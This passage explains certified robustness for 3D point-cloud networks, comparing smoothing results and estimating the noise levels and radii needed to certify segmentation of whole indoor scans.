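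FreqCert's smoothing baseline also looks unusually weak. Three years earlier, Chu and colleagues used smoothing to certify 77.3% of 256-point ModelNet40 objects at an L2 distance of 0.1, five times the distance at which FreqCert's baseline stopped certifying anything. That result and Fischer and colleagues' work on segmentation also contradict FreqCert's claim to be the first certification framework for point clouds under continuous L2 perturbations.

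### Could a guarantee cover a whole scene?

None of these certificates covers a whole room or road scan. 3DCertify's first stage can calculate the coordinate bands for a rotating scan of 300,000 points in about a tenth of a second, but Lorenz and colleagues did not carry the bands through a segmentation network at that scale.

The main obstacle for smoothing is that the certified radius applies to the whole input, so each point's share shrinks as the cloud grows. On a block of a room with 4,096 points, noise with σ = 1 cm and τ = 0.75 gives a radius of 0.67 cm, or about a tenth of a millimetre per point. The number of labels is less of an obstacle. Fischer and colleagues certified street photographs of about two million pixels, with a certified accuracy of up to 88% at a radius of 0.17.

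Tao and colleagues' attack on ScanNet allowed every coordinate to change by 1 cm. Covering such changes across 4,096 points would require a whole-cloud radius of 111 cm. With τ = 0.99, that radius requires noise with a standard deviation of 48 cm, which would leave little of the room's shape to segment. Raising τ to 0.9999 would lower the standard deviation only to 30 cm and require more than 150,000 noisy copies.

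A guarantee might be more practical for a network whose label for each point depends only on a small neighbourhood, because movements elsewhere in the room would not affect that label. If a label depended on just 32 points, guaranteeing it against movements of up to 1 cm on every axis would take a radius of 9.8 cm, which noise with a standard deviation of about 4 cm could provide at τ = 0.99. Fischer and colleagues mention related work that exploits locality in this way, but note that modern segmentation models commonly use information from the whole input. Noise of 4 cm is also large for an indoor scan. In Tao and colleagues' ScanNet tests, random movement of up to 5 cm, which has a smaller standard deviation, ruined the segmentation. Training on noisy scans would probably help.
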